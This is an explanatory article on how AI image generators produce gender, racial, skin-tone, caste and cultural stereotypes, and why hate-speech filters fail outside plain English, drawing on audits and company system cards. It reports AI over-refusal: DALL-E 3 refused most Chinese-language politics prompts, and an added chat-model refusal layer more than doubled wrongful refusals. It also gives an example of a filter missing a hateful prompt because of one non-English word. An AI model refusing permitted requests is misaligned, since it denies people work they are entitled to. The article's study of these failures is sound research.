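# Stereotypes in AI image generators and the weakness of hate speech safeguards outside English

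## How image generators and their safety filters work

An AI image generator makes pictures from a written request, called a prompt. By November 2026, people were making 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's products alone, according to the company's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). Researchers have repeatedly found that the pictures often contain stereotypes the user did not ask for, and that safeguards against hateful pictures and text work less reliably when the prompt is not in plain English.

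For *Going PLACES* (2026), Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues worked with universities in Ghana, Nigeria and India, where more than 500 students wrote prompts and reported the pictures they found harmful. One student in Ghana asked for a picture of a surgeon from the Ewe, a people of Ghana and Togo, performing heart surgery. The picture showed a white man operating on a sheep. The English word "ewe" presumably explains the sheep, but nothing in the prompt explains the white man.

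The researchers also ran prompts through two text filters. One prompt asked for a man serving raw pork in a *masjid*, a scene that many Muslims would find deeply insulting. A filter passed it as safe, but flagged it when "masjid" was replaced with "mosque". The image models in the study, which included Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Imagen 2, were old by 2026 standards, so a current product may well draw the surgeon correctly. The two examples are still useful because they show different failures, one in the image generator and the other in the filter.

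### Stereotypes and hate speech

*Stereotyped output* ties a group to a role, trait or setting that the prompt did not ask for. The prompt itself can be inoffensive, as "Ewe surgeon" was. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research, defines stereotyping bias in nearly the same way. A clearer example than the surgeon comes from the Indian students, in which a prompt for an Indian child playing at a construction site returned pictures of Indian children working there.

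That stereotype is visible in a single picture. Others show up only across many pictures, since one male engineer is no evidence of a stereotype but a hundred in a row are strong evidence. Measuring these stereotypes requires a *reference distribution* to compare the pictures with. *T2I-BiasBench* (Jaiswal, Arjaria and colleagues, 2026) defines bias as the gap between each group's share of the generated pictures and its share in the reference, which may be equal shares, real-world statistics or the shares expected in a given context. The choice of reference can change the result. Suppose that women make up 30 percent of a country's surgeons and 30 percent of the surgeons in the generated pictures. The generator then matches labour statistics but falls 20 percentage points short of equal shares.

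Anyone who writes the pork prompt outside a safety study, by contrast, probably wants the insult. The United Nations' 2019 Strategy and Plan of Action on Hate Speech gives a working definition of *hate speech* as any communication in speech, writing or behaviour that attacks people, or uses pejorative or discriminatory language about them, because of who they are. The grounds include religion, ethnicity, nationality, race, colour, descent and gender. The definition is broad and has no legal force. Filters enforce each company's own policy, which may be narrower.

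A filter that checks prompts can catch a hateful request if it can recognize the words in it. It cannot prevent a stereotyped image when the prompt is simply "a surgeon", because those words contain nothing objectionable.

Stereotypes and hate speech can overlap, though, because a degrading enough stereotype can be taken for hate speech even when the user meant no harm. The form that students filled in for Rastogi and colleagues listed stereotypes and hate as separate types of harm. Yet the researchers' own training example of hate came from the prompt "Indian man eating with hands on a street", which had returned a man sitting in the middle of the road, malnourished and half-dressed, although the prompt asked for neither.

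### From prompt to picture

Take a harmless prompt, "a person doing sports in Egypt", written in Arabic, and follow it through a commercial system.

The prompt first goes through a *safety filter*, a program that classifies prompts or pictures as allowed or not allowed. OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT Images 2.0, a document that sets out the model's risks and safeguards, describes classifiers that check each request before it reaches the image model. The system refuses requests that violate company policy. A prompt about sport in Egypt should pass, but a prompt about politics is less certain to. Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, found that DALL-E 3, an older OpenAI generator, refused 72 percent of their politics prompts about China in Chinese, and under 17 percent of the matching prompts for English-speaking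 contexts.

A language model then rewrites the prompt, usually making it longer, before the image is generated. This step is called *prompt revision*, and users typically cannot switch it off. The web versions of the products do not show the revised prompt, but developers can retrieve it from some systems, as Urman and colleagues did. In DALL-E 3's revision of the Egyptian prompt, the person was running along the Nile in Cairo with the pyramids in the background.

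The revision also changed the prompts' language. DALL-E 3 and Google's Imagen 4 returned every revised prompt in English, whatever the original language, while OpenAI's later GPT-Image-1.5 returned a little over half of them in other languages. Many generators translate prompts into English, according to AIhub's *An AI image generator for non-English speakers* (2026). The article describes NeoBabel, an open generator from the University of Amsterdam designed to work in six languages without this translation.

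An image model computes with numbers, so a *text encoder* first converts the revised prompt into long lists of numbers, giving similar numbers to phrases with related meanings. Developers often take an existing encoder, such as CLIP or T5, and leave it unchanged. CLIP learned by matching pictures to captions, and *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations* (Nguyen, Wallingford and colleagues, 2024) points out that those captions were exclusively English. The encoder can introduce bias before the drawing begins. Smith and colleagues note that if it places "doctor" close to words for men, the picture is more likely to show a man.

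Image generators usually draw by *diffusion*. In training, the developer adds random noise to a picture and has a neural network estimate that noise from the noisy picture and its caption. The training process then adjusts the network to improve its next estimate slightly. It repeats this over an enormous number of pictures and at every level of noise, from light grain to pure static. The trained network can then estimate what a slightly cleaner picture would look like from a noisy picture and a caption.

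To make a new picture, the system starts from pure static and runs the network repeatedly, removing some of the estimated noise each time. The numbers from the text encoder guide every step, so the static gradually turns into a picture that fits the prompt. Because the static is random, the same prompt gives a different picture each time, so auditors generate many pictures and count what they show. When a prompt leaves out details that a picture must show, such as a person's skin colour, age or clothes, the network fills them in from patterns in its training data.

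Newer systems do much of this in a single model. In March 2025, OpenAI built image generation into its language model GPT-4o, so that anything the model had learned could shape the picture, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025). Newer products can still include a separate revision step, as with GPT-Image-1.5.

The output filter is the last step. OpenAI's September 2026 system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 describes a safety model that checks all the text and images going into the generator, then checks the finished picture before the user sees it, and blocks whatever violates policy. A picture of a runner in front of the pyramids doesn't violate policy, so the user gets it with no indication of which step added the pyramids.

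### What the models learn from

Image generators are trained on pictures paired with captions, mostly from web pages. Few of these captions are careful descriptions. Many are alt text, which web pages attach to pictures for people who cannot see them, and many are just product names. *LAION-5B* (2022), which describes a public collection of more than five billion such pairs, prints a random sample that includes a spiral notebook with beach umbrellas on it, a decorated BMW and a right-angle grinder. Even in the multilingual part of that collection, ten languages account for 56 percent of the pairs, and most of the ten are European or East Asian.

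Nguyen and colleagues estimated that English captions make up about one-third of a raw web crawl, but developers rarely train on the raw crawl. They use a model to score how well each caption fits its picture, and they keep the best pairs. When Nguyen and colleagues kept the top fifth of a pool of 128 million pairs, 14.9 million of the remaining 25.6 million had English captions, or 58 percent. The English share probably rose partly because a scoring model that learned mostly from English captions will tend to give them higher scores.

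The proportion of English captions varies between web collections. *MURAL* (2021) describes a collection of 1.8 billion image-caption pairs in 110 languages in which over half the captions were English, even though its makers had filtered it very little. Commercial developers seldom publish equivalent figures for their own products. It is reasonable to guess that English makes up most of their captions too, but nobody outside the companies can check.

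The discarded material differs in content as well as language. Nguyen and colleagues translated all 128 million captions into English, filtered the pool again and trained a CLIP-type model on the result. When tested on photographs of common objects from different parts of the world, it did better in every region than a model trained on the ordinary filtered captions, and the biggest gain, 5.5 percent, was for Africa. Even stoves looked different in the pictures with non-English captions. The test measured object recognition, not image generation, but generators take their text encoders from models of this type, so some of the loss seems likely to carry over.

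### Guardrails and their errors

A *guardrail* is any measure that stops or alters harmful output. The filters on the system's input and output are classifiers that work on words or pixels. A classifier gives each item a score, say between 0 and 1, and the system blocks the item if the score passes a threshold. A classifier can score only the categories its developers defined. In the default set-up that Rastogi and colleagues used, Google's image classifier ShieldGemma 2 has three categories (violence, sexually explicit content and dangerous content) but none for hate.

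Developers can also train the chat model that receives image requests to refuse some of them itself, without a separate program. Which requests it refuses depends on its training, and so presumably on the languages of the training examples.

A guardrail can also act while the model is generating the image. At each denoising step, the system can work out which change would bring the image closer to an unwanted concept, then steer it in the opposite direction. Smith and colleagues list this kind of guidance among the methods for correcting demographic skews, so it can be used against stereotypes as well as hate. The user gets an image rather than a refusal, and may never learn that the guardrail altered it.

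Two numbers describe how well a filter works. The *detection rate* is the share of harmful items it flags, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of harmless items it flags. Suppose a filter receives 1,000 prompts, 100 of them hateful, and flags 80 of the hateful prompts and 45 of the 900 harmless ones. Its detection rate is 80 percent and its false alarm rate is 5 percent. Missing the other 20 hateful prompts is *under-detection*, and stopping the 45 harmless ones is *over-blocking*.

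Hateful prompts may be much rarer than one in ten. If only 10 prompts in 10,000 are hateful, the same filter catches 8 of them and, at a 5% false positive rate, wrongly stops about 500 harmless prompts.

Lowering the threshold catches more hate but also blocks more harmless requests. Adding another guardrail tends to have the same effect, and OpenAI (2025) published an example from GPT-4o's image generation. With filters on prompts and pictures alone, the system scored 0.955 for avoiding output that violates policy and 0.941 for not refusing requests that comply with it. Adding refusals by the chat model raised the first score to 0.971 and lowered the second to 0.856. If the scores are read as shares, the extra layer removed about a third of the remaining violations and more than doubled wrongful refusals, from 5.9 to 14.4 percent. The test conversations came from outside testers trying to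 get round the safeguards, so the rates for ordinary users would differ.

An overall detection rate can also hide a filter's poor performance in one language. If a filter detects 80 percent of hate in English and 40 percent in Hausa, and the hateful items in a test set are 95 percent English and 5 percent Hausa, the overall rate is 78 percent. Tens of millions of people speak Hausa, mostly in Nigeria and Niger, but it is a *low-resource language*, meaning one with little digitised text and training data. *Code-mixing*, the use of two or more languages in one sentence or message, makes it even harder to measure detection by language. The *masjid* prompt was almost entirely English, but one foreign word was enough to change the filter's result.

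Many low-resource languages belong to the *Global South*, a loose name for most of Africa, Latin America, the Middle East, and South and Southeast Asia. Some researchers prefer "Majority World". The Journal of Online Trust and Safety's *Special Issue on Digital Intersectionality and Marginalization in the Majority World* (2026) uses that term for the regions where most of the world's internet users live and which existing safety work has served poorly. In the same issue, Mustafa and Wu audited the multilingual benchmarks for AI safety and found systematic gaps in their coverage of low-resource languages, so some of these languages may have no published detection rate.

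## Gender, skin colour and occupation in generated images

In most audits of people in generated images, auditors send a prompt such as "a photo of a doctor" many times, label the apparent gender or race of the person in each picture, and compare the counts with a reference distribution such as labour statistics or equal shares.

### Skew, association and amplification

A *representation skew* is a gap between a group's share of the pictures and its share of a reference distribution, such as labour statistics or equal shares. Suppose that women make up 30 percent of a profession but appear in only 10 percent of a generator's pictures of it. Women are underrepresented by either reference, by 20 percentage points against labour statistics and 40 against equal shares. If a second generator shows women in 35 percent of its pictures, they are 5 points above labour statistics but 15 below equal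 shares, so two auditors using different references could recommend opposite corrections.

*Amplification* means that the output is more skewed than the reference distribution. The profession in the example is 20 points away from an even split. The first generator's pictures are 40 points away, so it doubled the imbalance, while the second generator slightly reduced it. Auditors need real-world statistics to detect amplification, because comparing the pictures only with equal shares does not show whether the generator copied an imbalance or made it worse.

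A *stereotyped association* links a group to a role or trait. An auditor can find one by comparing the images from different prompts, without any outside statistics. If a generator draws every nurse as a woman and every engineer as a man, the association is about as strong as it can be. But an audit that pooled equal numbers of nurses and engineers would find that half of the people were women, and so no overall skew.

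Race has more than two categories, so a disparity is harder to state as a single number. Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026) use the total variation distance in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*. They add up the absolute differences between each group's share of the pictures and its share of the reference, then halve the sum. If the reference is 60 percent white, 20 percent Hispanic, 15 percent Black and 5 percent Asian, and the pictures are 80, 10, 5 and 5 percent, the differences are 20, 10, 10 and 0 points. Half of their sum is 20 points, or 0.20, which means a fifth of the pictures would have to show someone from another group to match the reference.

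Using official statistics as a benchmark still involves choices. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) compared pictures with US labour data and had to choose a figure for the share of cleaners who are women. Women make up about 29 percent of janitors and building cleaners and 89 percent of maids and housekeepers. Gupta and Brown used 46 percent and warned readers to treat it with caution. It is also debatable whether a generator should match the labour force at all. About 5 percent of US lawyers are Black, as Mucher and colleagues point out, and a school might reasonably want pictures that show the profession as more open than that.

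### Labelling the pictures

The most direct method is to ask people to label the pictures. In *T2IBias*, Sufian, Distante and colleagues (2025) had nine people of different racial backgrounds independently label 5,000 pictures, choosing from seven racial categories and two genders. They used the majority label and left out any picture without one. This approach is careful, but it removes the most ambiguous faces, so the results describe only people who clearly looked like members of one group.

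Software can label faces more cheaply than people can. Several auditors use DeepFace, an open-source program that estimates gender, race and age from a face. Others use a vision-language model, which is a chat model that accepts pictures as well as text. Mucher and colleagues asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to put each face into exactly one category: white, Black, Asian, Hispanic/Latino or other. Two members of the team then labelled 300 of the pictures themselves. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two labellers agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.79 between the two people and averaged 0.72 between a person and Gemini.

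Gemini was nearly as good as a second person at labelling faces, except Hispanic ones. Agreement on that category was only 0.46 by a related measure for three labellers. Gemini often chose "Hispanic" where the people chose "white", and the two people also disagreed with each other. Any published figure for Hispanic faces is therefore less reliable than those for other groups.

Some auditors measure skin tone instead of using racial categories. A dermatologist devised the six-type Fitzpatrick scale to describe how skin reacts to sunlight, and it distinguishes light skin better than dark. The Monk scale, designed for uses like this one, runs from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest). The 11-step PERLA scale is numbered in the opposite direction, so higher numbers mean lighter skin.

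People are rather poor at using such scales. Maurya, Shukla and Panat (2026), in *Colorism in Multimodal AI*, tested 60 volunteers and three vision-language models on photographs of 19 people whose Monk tones were already known. The volunteers were off by about 1.5 steps on average, and the best volunteer by 1.2. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini was off by 0.9. The researchers therefore used GPT-5 mini to label their generated portraits, though they had tested it only on photographs.

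Skin colour can also be measured directly. Balestrio (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, first corrected each picture's colours, using the brightest parts of the background as a reference for white. Image generators tend to produce warm, cinematic light, and lighting can shift a person's apparent tone by more than one Monk step. A program then located the face and cut out the eyes, eyebrows, nostrils and lips. It grouped the remaining pixels by colour, averaged the largest groups, and picked the closest shade on each scale.

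A more basic objection is that nobody can determine a person's gender or race from their face. Gender depends partly on how people identify, and racial categories differ between countries. The people in these pictures do not exist, so nobody can ask them. Auditors largely accept this. Mucher and colleagues write that race has no possible ground truth, especially in generated images, and *Strike a POSE* (2026), an audit of how generators depict men and women in the same jobs, describes its gender labels as the gender a model perceives. Auditors reply that they should measure perception, because viewers also judge a picture by how the person looks.

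That reply works well for large gaps. If nine labellers see a white man in every picture of a chief executive, the man's hypothetical identity makes no difference. The reply is weaker for small gaps and for categories on which viewers disagree. It also doesn't cover non-binary people, since all the gender audits described here sort faces into men and women.

Mucher and colleagues, at the University of Virginia, added a method borrowed from US anti-discrimination law. US courts have long accepted *proxies*, facts that correlate with race without naming it, as evidence of discrimination. A bank that refuses mortgages in certain neighbourhoods may be discriminating even if its forms never mention race. The researchers used occupations, places and surnames as proxies in prompts such as "A person from Baltimore" and "A person with the last name Charles". The US Census publishes the racial make-up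 of each group, which provides a reference distribution for every prompt.

The lawyers justify the method by saying that a public body in the United States can rarely require a company's pictures to meet racial targets. The researchers argue that a school district faces less legal risk if it only measures how a product's pictures differ from Census figures. The proxies do not solve the labelling problem, however, because Gemini still has to classify each face by apparent race.

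### Gender in pictures of work

Two studies from 2023 tested image generators that are now several generations old. Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 2 prompts about jobs and traits that mentioned no gender or race, and concluded that the pictures exaggerated existing inequalities. Luccioni and colleagues tested about 150 occupations in Stable Diffusion and other generators, and found that the images showed mostly white men.

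*Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (Contreras, 2025) tested commercial systems in July and August 2025. Contreras works at Aymara, the company whose tool wrote the prompts and scored the pictures. The 75 prompts described people at work without giving their gender: 25 in jobs stereotyped as male, 25 in jobs stereotyped as female and 25 in jobs with no strong stereotype. Each system made one picture per prompt, except for ten refusals, which left 965 pictures. A person checked 140 of them and agreed with the tool on 135.

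Men appeared in 93.0 percent of the pictures for male-stereotyped jobs but hold 81.1 percent of those jobs in the United States, so the pictures amplified the stereotype by 11.9 percentage points. For female-stereotyped jobs, men appeared in 22.5 percent of the pictures and hold 17.0 percent of the jobs. These pictures were slightly less stereotyped than the labour force, though this difference could be due to chance. Contreras's text says they showed too few men, but his averages show too many. Men hold half of the jobs with no strong stereotype but appeared in 68.3 percent of the pictures, the largest departure from the labour statistics.

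Taken together, the three results look less like a general exaggeration of stereotypes than a preference for drawing men, which adds to the stereotype in male jobs and works against it in female ones. The systems differed a great deal, though. These are the percentages of pictures that showed men for five of the 13:

| Image generator | Male-stereotyped jobs | Female-stereotyped jobs | Other jobs | All jobs |
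|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recraft V3 | 100 | 24 | 96 | 73.3 |
| GPT Image 1 (OpenAI) | 96 | 16 | 88 | 66.7 |
| Imagen 4 (Google) | 96 | 16 | 44 | 52.0 |
| Nova Canvas (Amazon) | 64 | 37.5 | 44 | 48.6 |
| Gen-4 (Runway) | 96 | 4 | 40 | 46.7 |

Gen-4 generated the fewest men overall, close to an even split, yet it had the strongest stereotyped association of all 13 systems. An audit that reported only the last column would have ranked it among the fairest. Contreras also compared how far each system's pictures were from an even split with how far the US labour force was. Gen-4 exaggerated the US imbalance by 44 percent, and Nova Canvas reduced it by 59 percent.

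Contreras takes Nova Canvas as evidence that developers can avoid strong gender bias, perhaps by rewriting prompts behind the scenes. Nova Canvas did far better than the other generators, and its 26-point gap between male and female jobs was not statistically significant. But he had only about 25 pictures for each type of job, and with so few, even a fairly large gap can fail a significance test. Nova Canvas may well stereotype jobs too, though less than the others.

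Gupta and Brown generated 8,000 pictures with four versions of Stable Diffusion, from 1.5 to 3 Medium, using five phrasings for each of 20 occupations. DeepFace classified 76.4 percent of the people as men. The occupations were chosen to roughly balance male and female ones, and women hold about half of the jobs in them on average, so the choice of reference makes little difference to the overall result. On average, women's share of the pictures was 20 to 31 percentage points below their share of the workforce, depending on the version. For example, women make up 48 percent of US scientists but between 1 and 18 percent of the scientists in the pictures.

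Their most surprising result concerns jobs that mostly women do. DeepFace labelled 57.6 percent of the people in those pictures as men, which would reverse the stereotype rather than amplify it. There is good reason to doubt this result, because DeepFace labelled 40 percent of the nurses drawn by SDXL, one of the four versions, as men. When Sufian and colleagues tested a version of SDXL, their human labellers found that nearly all of its nurses and caregivers were women.

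The gap between almost no male nurses in one study and 40 percent in the other seems more likely to come from DeepFace mistaking many women for men than from the teams' different prompts or the fairly low resolution of Gupta and Brown's SDXL pictures. Gupta and Brown checked only 50 pictures by eye. If DeepFace did make this mistake, the average shortfall of 20 to 31 points is also too large. The results for jobs such as programmer, where 97 to 100 percent of the people were men, are probably reliable, because the human labellers also found that men dominated the high-status professions.

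Sufian and colleagues used five open models to generate 100 images each for ten professions. None of the chief executives generated by Qwen-Image and Kandinsky 3.0 were women, and only 3 percent of those generated by FLUX.1-dev were.

*BAFIS* (2026) compares several generators with German labour statistics and, unlike earlier work with US data, reports that they do not amplify gender bias. DALL-E 3 drew men and women about equally, and FLUX.1-dev drew more women. This weakens the claim that image generators always exaggerate the real imbalance. It is weaker evidence about stereotyped associations, because a generator can draw men and women equally often overall and still make such associations, as Gen-4 did. The comparison is also approximate, because the 151 occupations in the prompts do not directly match the categories in the German statistics.

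### A person with no occupation

Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel (2026), in *Gender bias in text-to-image generative artificial intelligence*, found that image generators did not return mostly men when prompted for just "a person". Before collecting their data, they had registered the prediction that most of the images would show men, as one would expect if generators default to drawing men when a job gives no hint of gender.

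The researchers made 1,344 portraits with DALL-E 3, Midjourney 6.1 and SDXL. They did this in two rounds about four weeks apart, in March and April 2025, to reduce the risk that a brief change in one product would distort the results. One researcher labelled the gender of each person, and a second labelled a fifth of the pictures and agreed every time. They compared the results with an equal split between women and men. For the prompt "person", 73.4 percent of the pictures showed women. The researchers suspect that developers' attempts to correct an earlier male bias may have gone too far.

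Adding "competent" to the prompt "person" reversed the result. Only 23.4 percent of the pictures showed women, and the odds of getting a man were nine times higher than for "person" alone. The share of women fell from 87.5 percent to zero in SDXL (none in 64 pictures), from 48 to 28 percent in DALL-E 3, and from 84 to 42 percent in Midjourney. Adding "warm" made almost no difference, although the researchers had expected it to produce more women.

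The finding about competence is more robust than most in this field because it compares two prompts with each other. It does not depend on the actual share of competent people who are women, which nobody knows.

Balestrio tested two newer products, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, in the versions available in late January 2026. He chose four phrases that most people would treat as interchangeable and generated 400 images with each phrase on each system, for a total of 3,200. The two systems had opposite defaults, with DeepFace classifying 93.7 percent of the people in Gemini's images as women and 70.6 percent of those in GPT's as men. If DeepFace does tend to mistake women for men, GPT's figure may be somewhat too high, but that error cannot explain Gemini's.

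GPT's default gender also depended heavily on the phrase used in the prompt. Men made up 99 percent of the pictures for "a human being", 92 percent for "an individual" and 64 percent for "a person", but 27.5 percent for "someone", so testing only "someone" would have suggested a bias towards women.

Many audits use a single phrasing, so their figures may be less general than they look. Gupta and Brown varied the phrasing and concluded that newer versions of Stable Diffusion were more sensitive to wording. But they had only 20 pictures for each phrasing of each job, so chance alone would produce much of the variation they measured. Balestrio had 400 pictures per phrase, which is enough to rule out chance.

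The two products hardly differed on race. DeepFace classified 96.4 percent of all the people as white. It classified nobody in Gemini's 1,600 pictures as Black or Asian, and in GPT's pictures it classified 38 people as Black and 6 as Asian. There are no labour statistics for "someone", but the products are sold worldwide, and no plausible global reference population is 96 percent white.

Skin tones varied more than racial labels. The people GPT generated averaged about 3.5 on the Monk scale, while Gemini's averaged between 4.2 and 5.1, depending on the phrase. Make-up may explain some of that difference, because nearly all of Gemini's people were women, and Balestrio noticed that the women often had blush on their cheeks, which made the measured tone darker.

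### Race, skin tone and status

When a prompt names an occupation, the racial mix of the images depends as much on the model as on the job. Sufian and colleagues found that FLUX.1-dev drew every chief executive as white. Kandinsky 3.0 drew mostly white people, but 75 percent of its caregivers were Black. Stable Diffusion 3.5 had the widest racial mix, although 60 to 85 percent of the people it drew for each job were still white.

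Sufian and colleagues did not compare the images with labour statistics, so their results show skews and associations but do not establish their claim that all five models amplify society's imbalances. Some of their figures suggest the opposite. Of the lawyers drawn by Stable Diffusion 3.5, 27 percent were Black, which is more than five times the share among US lawyers and nearly double what an equal split among the seven racial categories would give.

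The results for Qwen-Image, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, show how much the choice of country for comparison matters. In nine of the ten professions, 95 to 99 percent of the people it generated were East Asian, and Sufian and colleagues rank it last for fairness. Its doctors and teachers would roughly match Chinese labour statistics but are far from US or worldwide figures. Politicians were the exception, at 98 percent white, and it is hard to think of a reference population that would justify both results.

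The Virginia audit provides more information about how the images compare with real-world proportions, at least for the United States. Mucher and colleagues chose 50 occupations, 50 places and 50 surnames, and made 100 pictures for each with Google's Imagen 4 Fast, Flux Schnell and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo. The average distance from the Census was 0.31 for the first two models and 0.45 for Stable Diffusion, which means that between about a third and nearly half of the pictures would have had to show someone of another race to match the Census.

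All three generators drew too few Black people. Imagen 4 Fast was the worst, with 172 in some 15,000 pictures, or about 1 percent. It drew too few on every prompt for which the Census share was above 5 percent, and the largest gaps were for places and surnames with large Black populations. The generators did much better with surnames that point to one national origin. For "Schmidt", "Chen" and "Kim", the distance was below 0.1 in all three. They seem to have learned which groups distinctive names are associated with, and to default to other groups for a name like "Charles", which is common among both Black and white Americans.

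Stable Diffusion was furthest from the Census, partly because it generated so many images of Asian people, which the researchers note would be closer to the world's population than to that of the United States. It also produced the darkest and most varied skin tones. How a buyer ranks it would therefore depend on whether they want a match with US demographics or a range of skin tones.

Mucher and colleagues found no statistically significant link between skin tone and earnings among the Black workers Flux Schnell generated. Maurya and colleagues found a strong link, but they specified income in the prompt. For each of 210 occupations, they asked for an ID-card portrait of a worker "from a high income family" or "from a low income family". Some job titles were local, such as "boda boda driver", an East African motorcycle taxi driver. Each prompt also had a stricter version that required a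 neutral expression, a plain background and no make-up. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, GPT-5 Image Mini and Grok 2 Image produced 2,515 usable portraits in total.

With "high income" in the prompt, 96.4 percent of the people in the images had light skin, defined as the lighter half of the Monk scale, compared with 69.4 percent with "low income". The difference was largest for GPT-5 Image Mini, where the share fell from 97.9 to 59.7 percent. The average shift was about 1.6 Monk steps for that model, 1.5 for Gemini and 0.8 for Grok. The stricter prompts produced lighter faces overall and somewhat smaller income gaps, but the reduction in the gaps could have been due to chance.

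Each occupation appears with both incomes, so the mix of jobs cannot explain the difference. Errors by GPT-5 mini, which labelled the portraits, probably cannot explain it either, unless the model labelled skin colour differently in pictures of poorer-looking people. Shabby clothes or dim light might have affected its labels, and the researchers did not check the labels on generated faces against human ones.

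The result is still good evidence of a stereotyped association between wealth and light skin. Maurya and colleagues also describe it as amplification. That may be right, but darker skin goes with lower income in many societies, as their literature review explains, and they did not compare the size of the gap in the portraits with the gap in any population.

### How the people look

An image generator could draw the right number of women and still stereotype them in how it draws them. To test this, Weinmann and colleagues made 768 of their portraits with the prompts "man" and "woman". Women's faces filled 10 percent of the picture on average, compared with 13 percent for men, and women tilted their heads slightly more. DALL-E 3 and SDXL made nearly everyone smile, women more broadly than men, while Midjourney made almost nobody smile. Earlier research links large faces to an impression of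 competence, and smiles and tilted heads to low dominance.

These differences are modest, and only DALL-E 3 showed all three. The average head tilt was 7.7 degrees for women and 5.6 for men, a difference nobody would notice in one portrait. *Strike a POSE*, which covers 20 occupations in four open generators, reports a more visible difference, with men shown doing the job more often than women. Vision models did all of the labelling in that study, and no human checked it.

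Image generators may also make darker-skinned people look more alike. Mucher and colleagues used a program that turns each face into a list of numbers, so that similar faces get similar lists. In all three generators, darker-skinned faces resembled each other more than lighter-skinned faces did. The effect was largest in Imagen 4 Fast, but only 40 of its pictures showed skin in the darkest range, which is too few for a firm conclusion about that model.

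The broadest recent audit, *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Dennison and colleagues, 2026), collected 51,300 faces from 27 image generators. Most of the prompts named a race or nationality, a sex and an occupation, and none mentioned looks. Three programs trained on people's judgements of attractiveness scored the faces. The highest-scoring group varied by program, but all three gave the lowest scores to faces from prompts for Black, Ethiopian and Nigerian people, with Nigerians last.

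Alvero and colleagues ran the same programs on photographs of real people to check whether the gaps came from prejudices the programs had learned from the people who trained them. White people scored higher than Black people by 0.23, 0.38 and 0.03 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread) in the photographs, and by 0.61, 0.74 and 0.17 in the generated faces. The generated faces therefore amplified the gap relative to the photographs, since a program that simply scored Black faces lower by a fixed amount would have produced the same gap both times. The programs might still score generated faces differently because of their smooth finish, and the photographs came from research collections that do not represent any particular population.

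The researchers also tested whether such faces affect real people by having 570 US adults rate job applicants whose profiles included photographs. Participants who saw eight attractive AI-generated faces among the profiles put 72.5 percent of the real applicants through to an interview, while those who saw only real faces put through 77.4 percent of the same applicants. The researchers had picked the eight faces for their looks, so ordinary generated pictures would probably have a smaller effect.

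### Whether newer models are less biased

Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) report the most optimistic findings in *Exploring Bias in over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models*. They tested 103 models released between August 2022 and December 2024. They found that foundation models, the general-purpose models that others build on, were becoming less biased, while models that hobbyists had adapted for anime and other art styles were becoming more biased.

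However, they measured bias in pictures of objects, not the gender or race of the people a model draws in jobs such as surgeon. Their prompts asked for three pictures each of 100 random objects. A model scored badly if it left out things the prompt asked for, added things the prompt did not mention, or kept adding the same things. A tree behind a requested apple counts as bias by this definition. The pyramids that DALL-E 3 put behind an Egyptian runner are a similar kind of addition.

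The improvement was also uneven. Stable Diffusion's combined score, where lower is better, went from -1.64 in version 1.4 to -1.69 in version 2.1 and -1.77 in the large version of 3.5. SDXL, released between 2.1 and 3.5, scored worse than all three, at -1.45.

Gupta and Brown measured gender and also found SDXL the worst of their four versions. Men made up 77 percent of the people in versions 1.5 and 2.1, 81 percent in SDXL and 70 percent in 3 Medium. Their title, *Newer Is Not Fairer*, is only partly right, because the result again depends on the basis for comparison. The newest version was no better than the oldest when each job was compared with an even split between men and women. It was the best of the four when compared with labour statistics, underrepresenting women by an average of 20 percentage points, compared with 27 for version 1.5. Its images of teachers and social workers improved,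 but those of pilots got worse, with men making up 98 percent. DeepFace classified 57 percent of the people in the oldest version's images as white, and 62 percent in the newest version's.

Software and human raters disagreed about how the attractiveness of generated people has changed. The programs that Alvero and colleagues used rated people made by recent versions of Midjourney and OpenAI's generator as less unrealistically attractive than those made by earlier versions. Human raters saw little change in OpenAI's faces and thought Midjourney's had become more attractive. The programs were trained on photographs and may not detect what makes a modern generated face appealing. Audits that rely on software to track progress could contain similar errors about gender and race.

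There is little evidence on the products people were using in late 2026. The most recent count of gender and skin tone in major commercial systems is based on Balestrio's pictures from January 2026, and OpenAI has since replaced GPT Image 1.5. No comparable audit turned up for OpenAI's GPT Image 2 or its later Images 2.5 and 2.6, Google's Nano Banana 2 and Nano Banana Pro, Midjourney v8, xAI's Grok Imagine or FLUX.2. Alvero and colleagues tested most of these, but their main prompts specified the person's race and sex, so the results don't show whom the products draw when a user asks only for a doctor.

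## Countries, cultures and castes in generated images and text

Most audits of generated people use categories that matter in the United States, such as white, Black, Asian and Hispanic. Such an audit would label nearly everyone in 100 pictures of Indian weddings as Asian. It could not record that every couple was Hindu, or that every family looked rich and upper-caste.

### What race and gender leave out

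Caste is a hereditary ranking of social groups, found mainly in South Asia and among people with roots there. Brahmins are traditionally at the top, and Dalits, whom other castes long treated as untouchable, are at the bottom. India's government sorts the thousands of castes into broad legal groups: Scheduled Castes (mostly Dalits), Scheduled Tribes, Other Backward Classes, and a remainder usually called the General castes. *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (Seth, Choudhary and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first three groups make up about 64 percent of Indians (some 900 million people). It contrasts this with the research on bias in language technology, which includes more than 380 papers on gender and race but hardly any on caste.

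A face does not show a person's caste, so better face-labelling software would not help identify it. Surnames, jobs, and the house or clothes in a picture can signal caste, but only to someone who knows the signals. Most Americans would not know that many Indians associate the surname Valmiki with communities forced to clean sewers and latrines. Religion and region raise similar problems, since an auditor has to recognize a ritual or a style of dress before noticing that it is in the wrong place.

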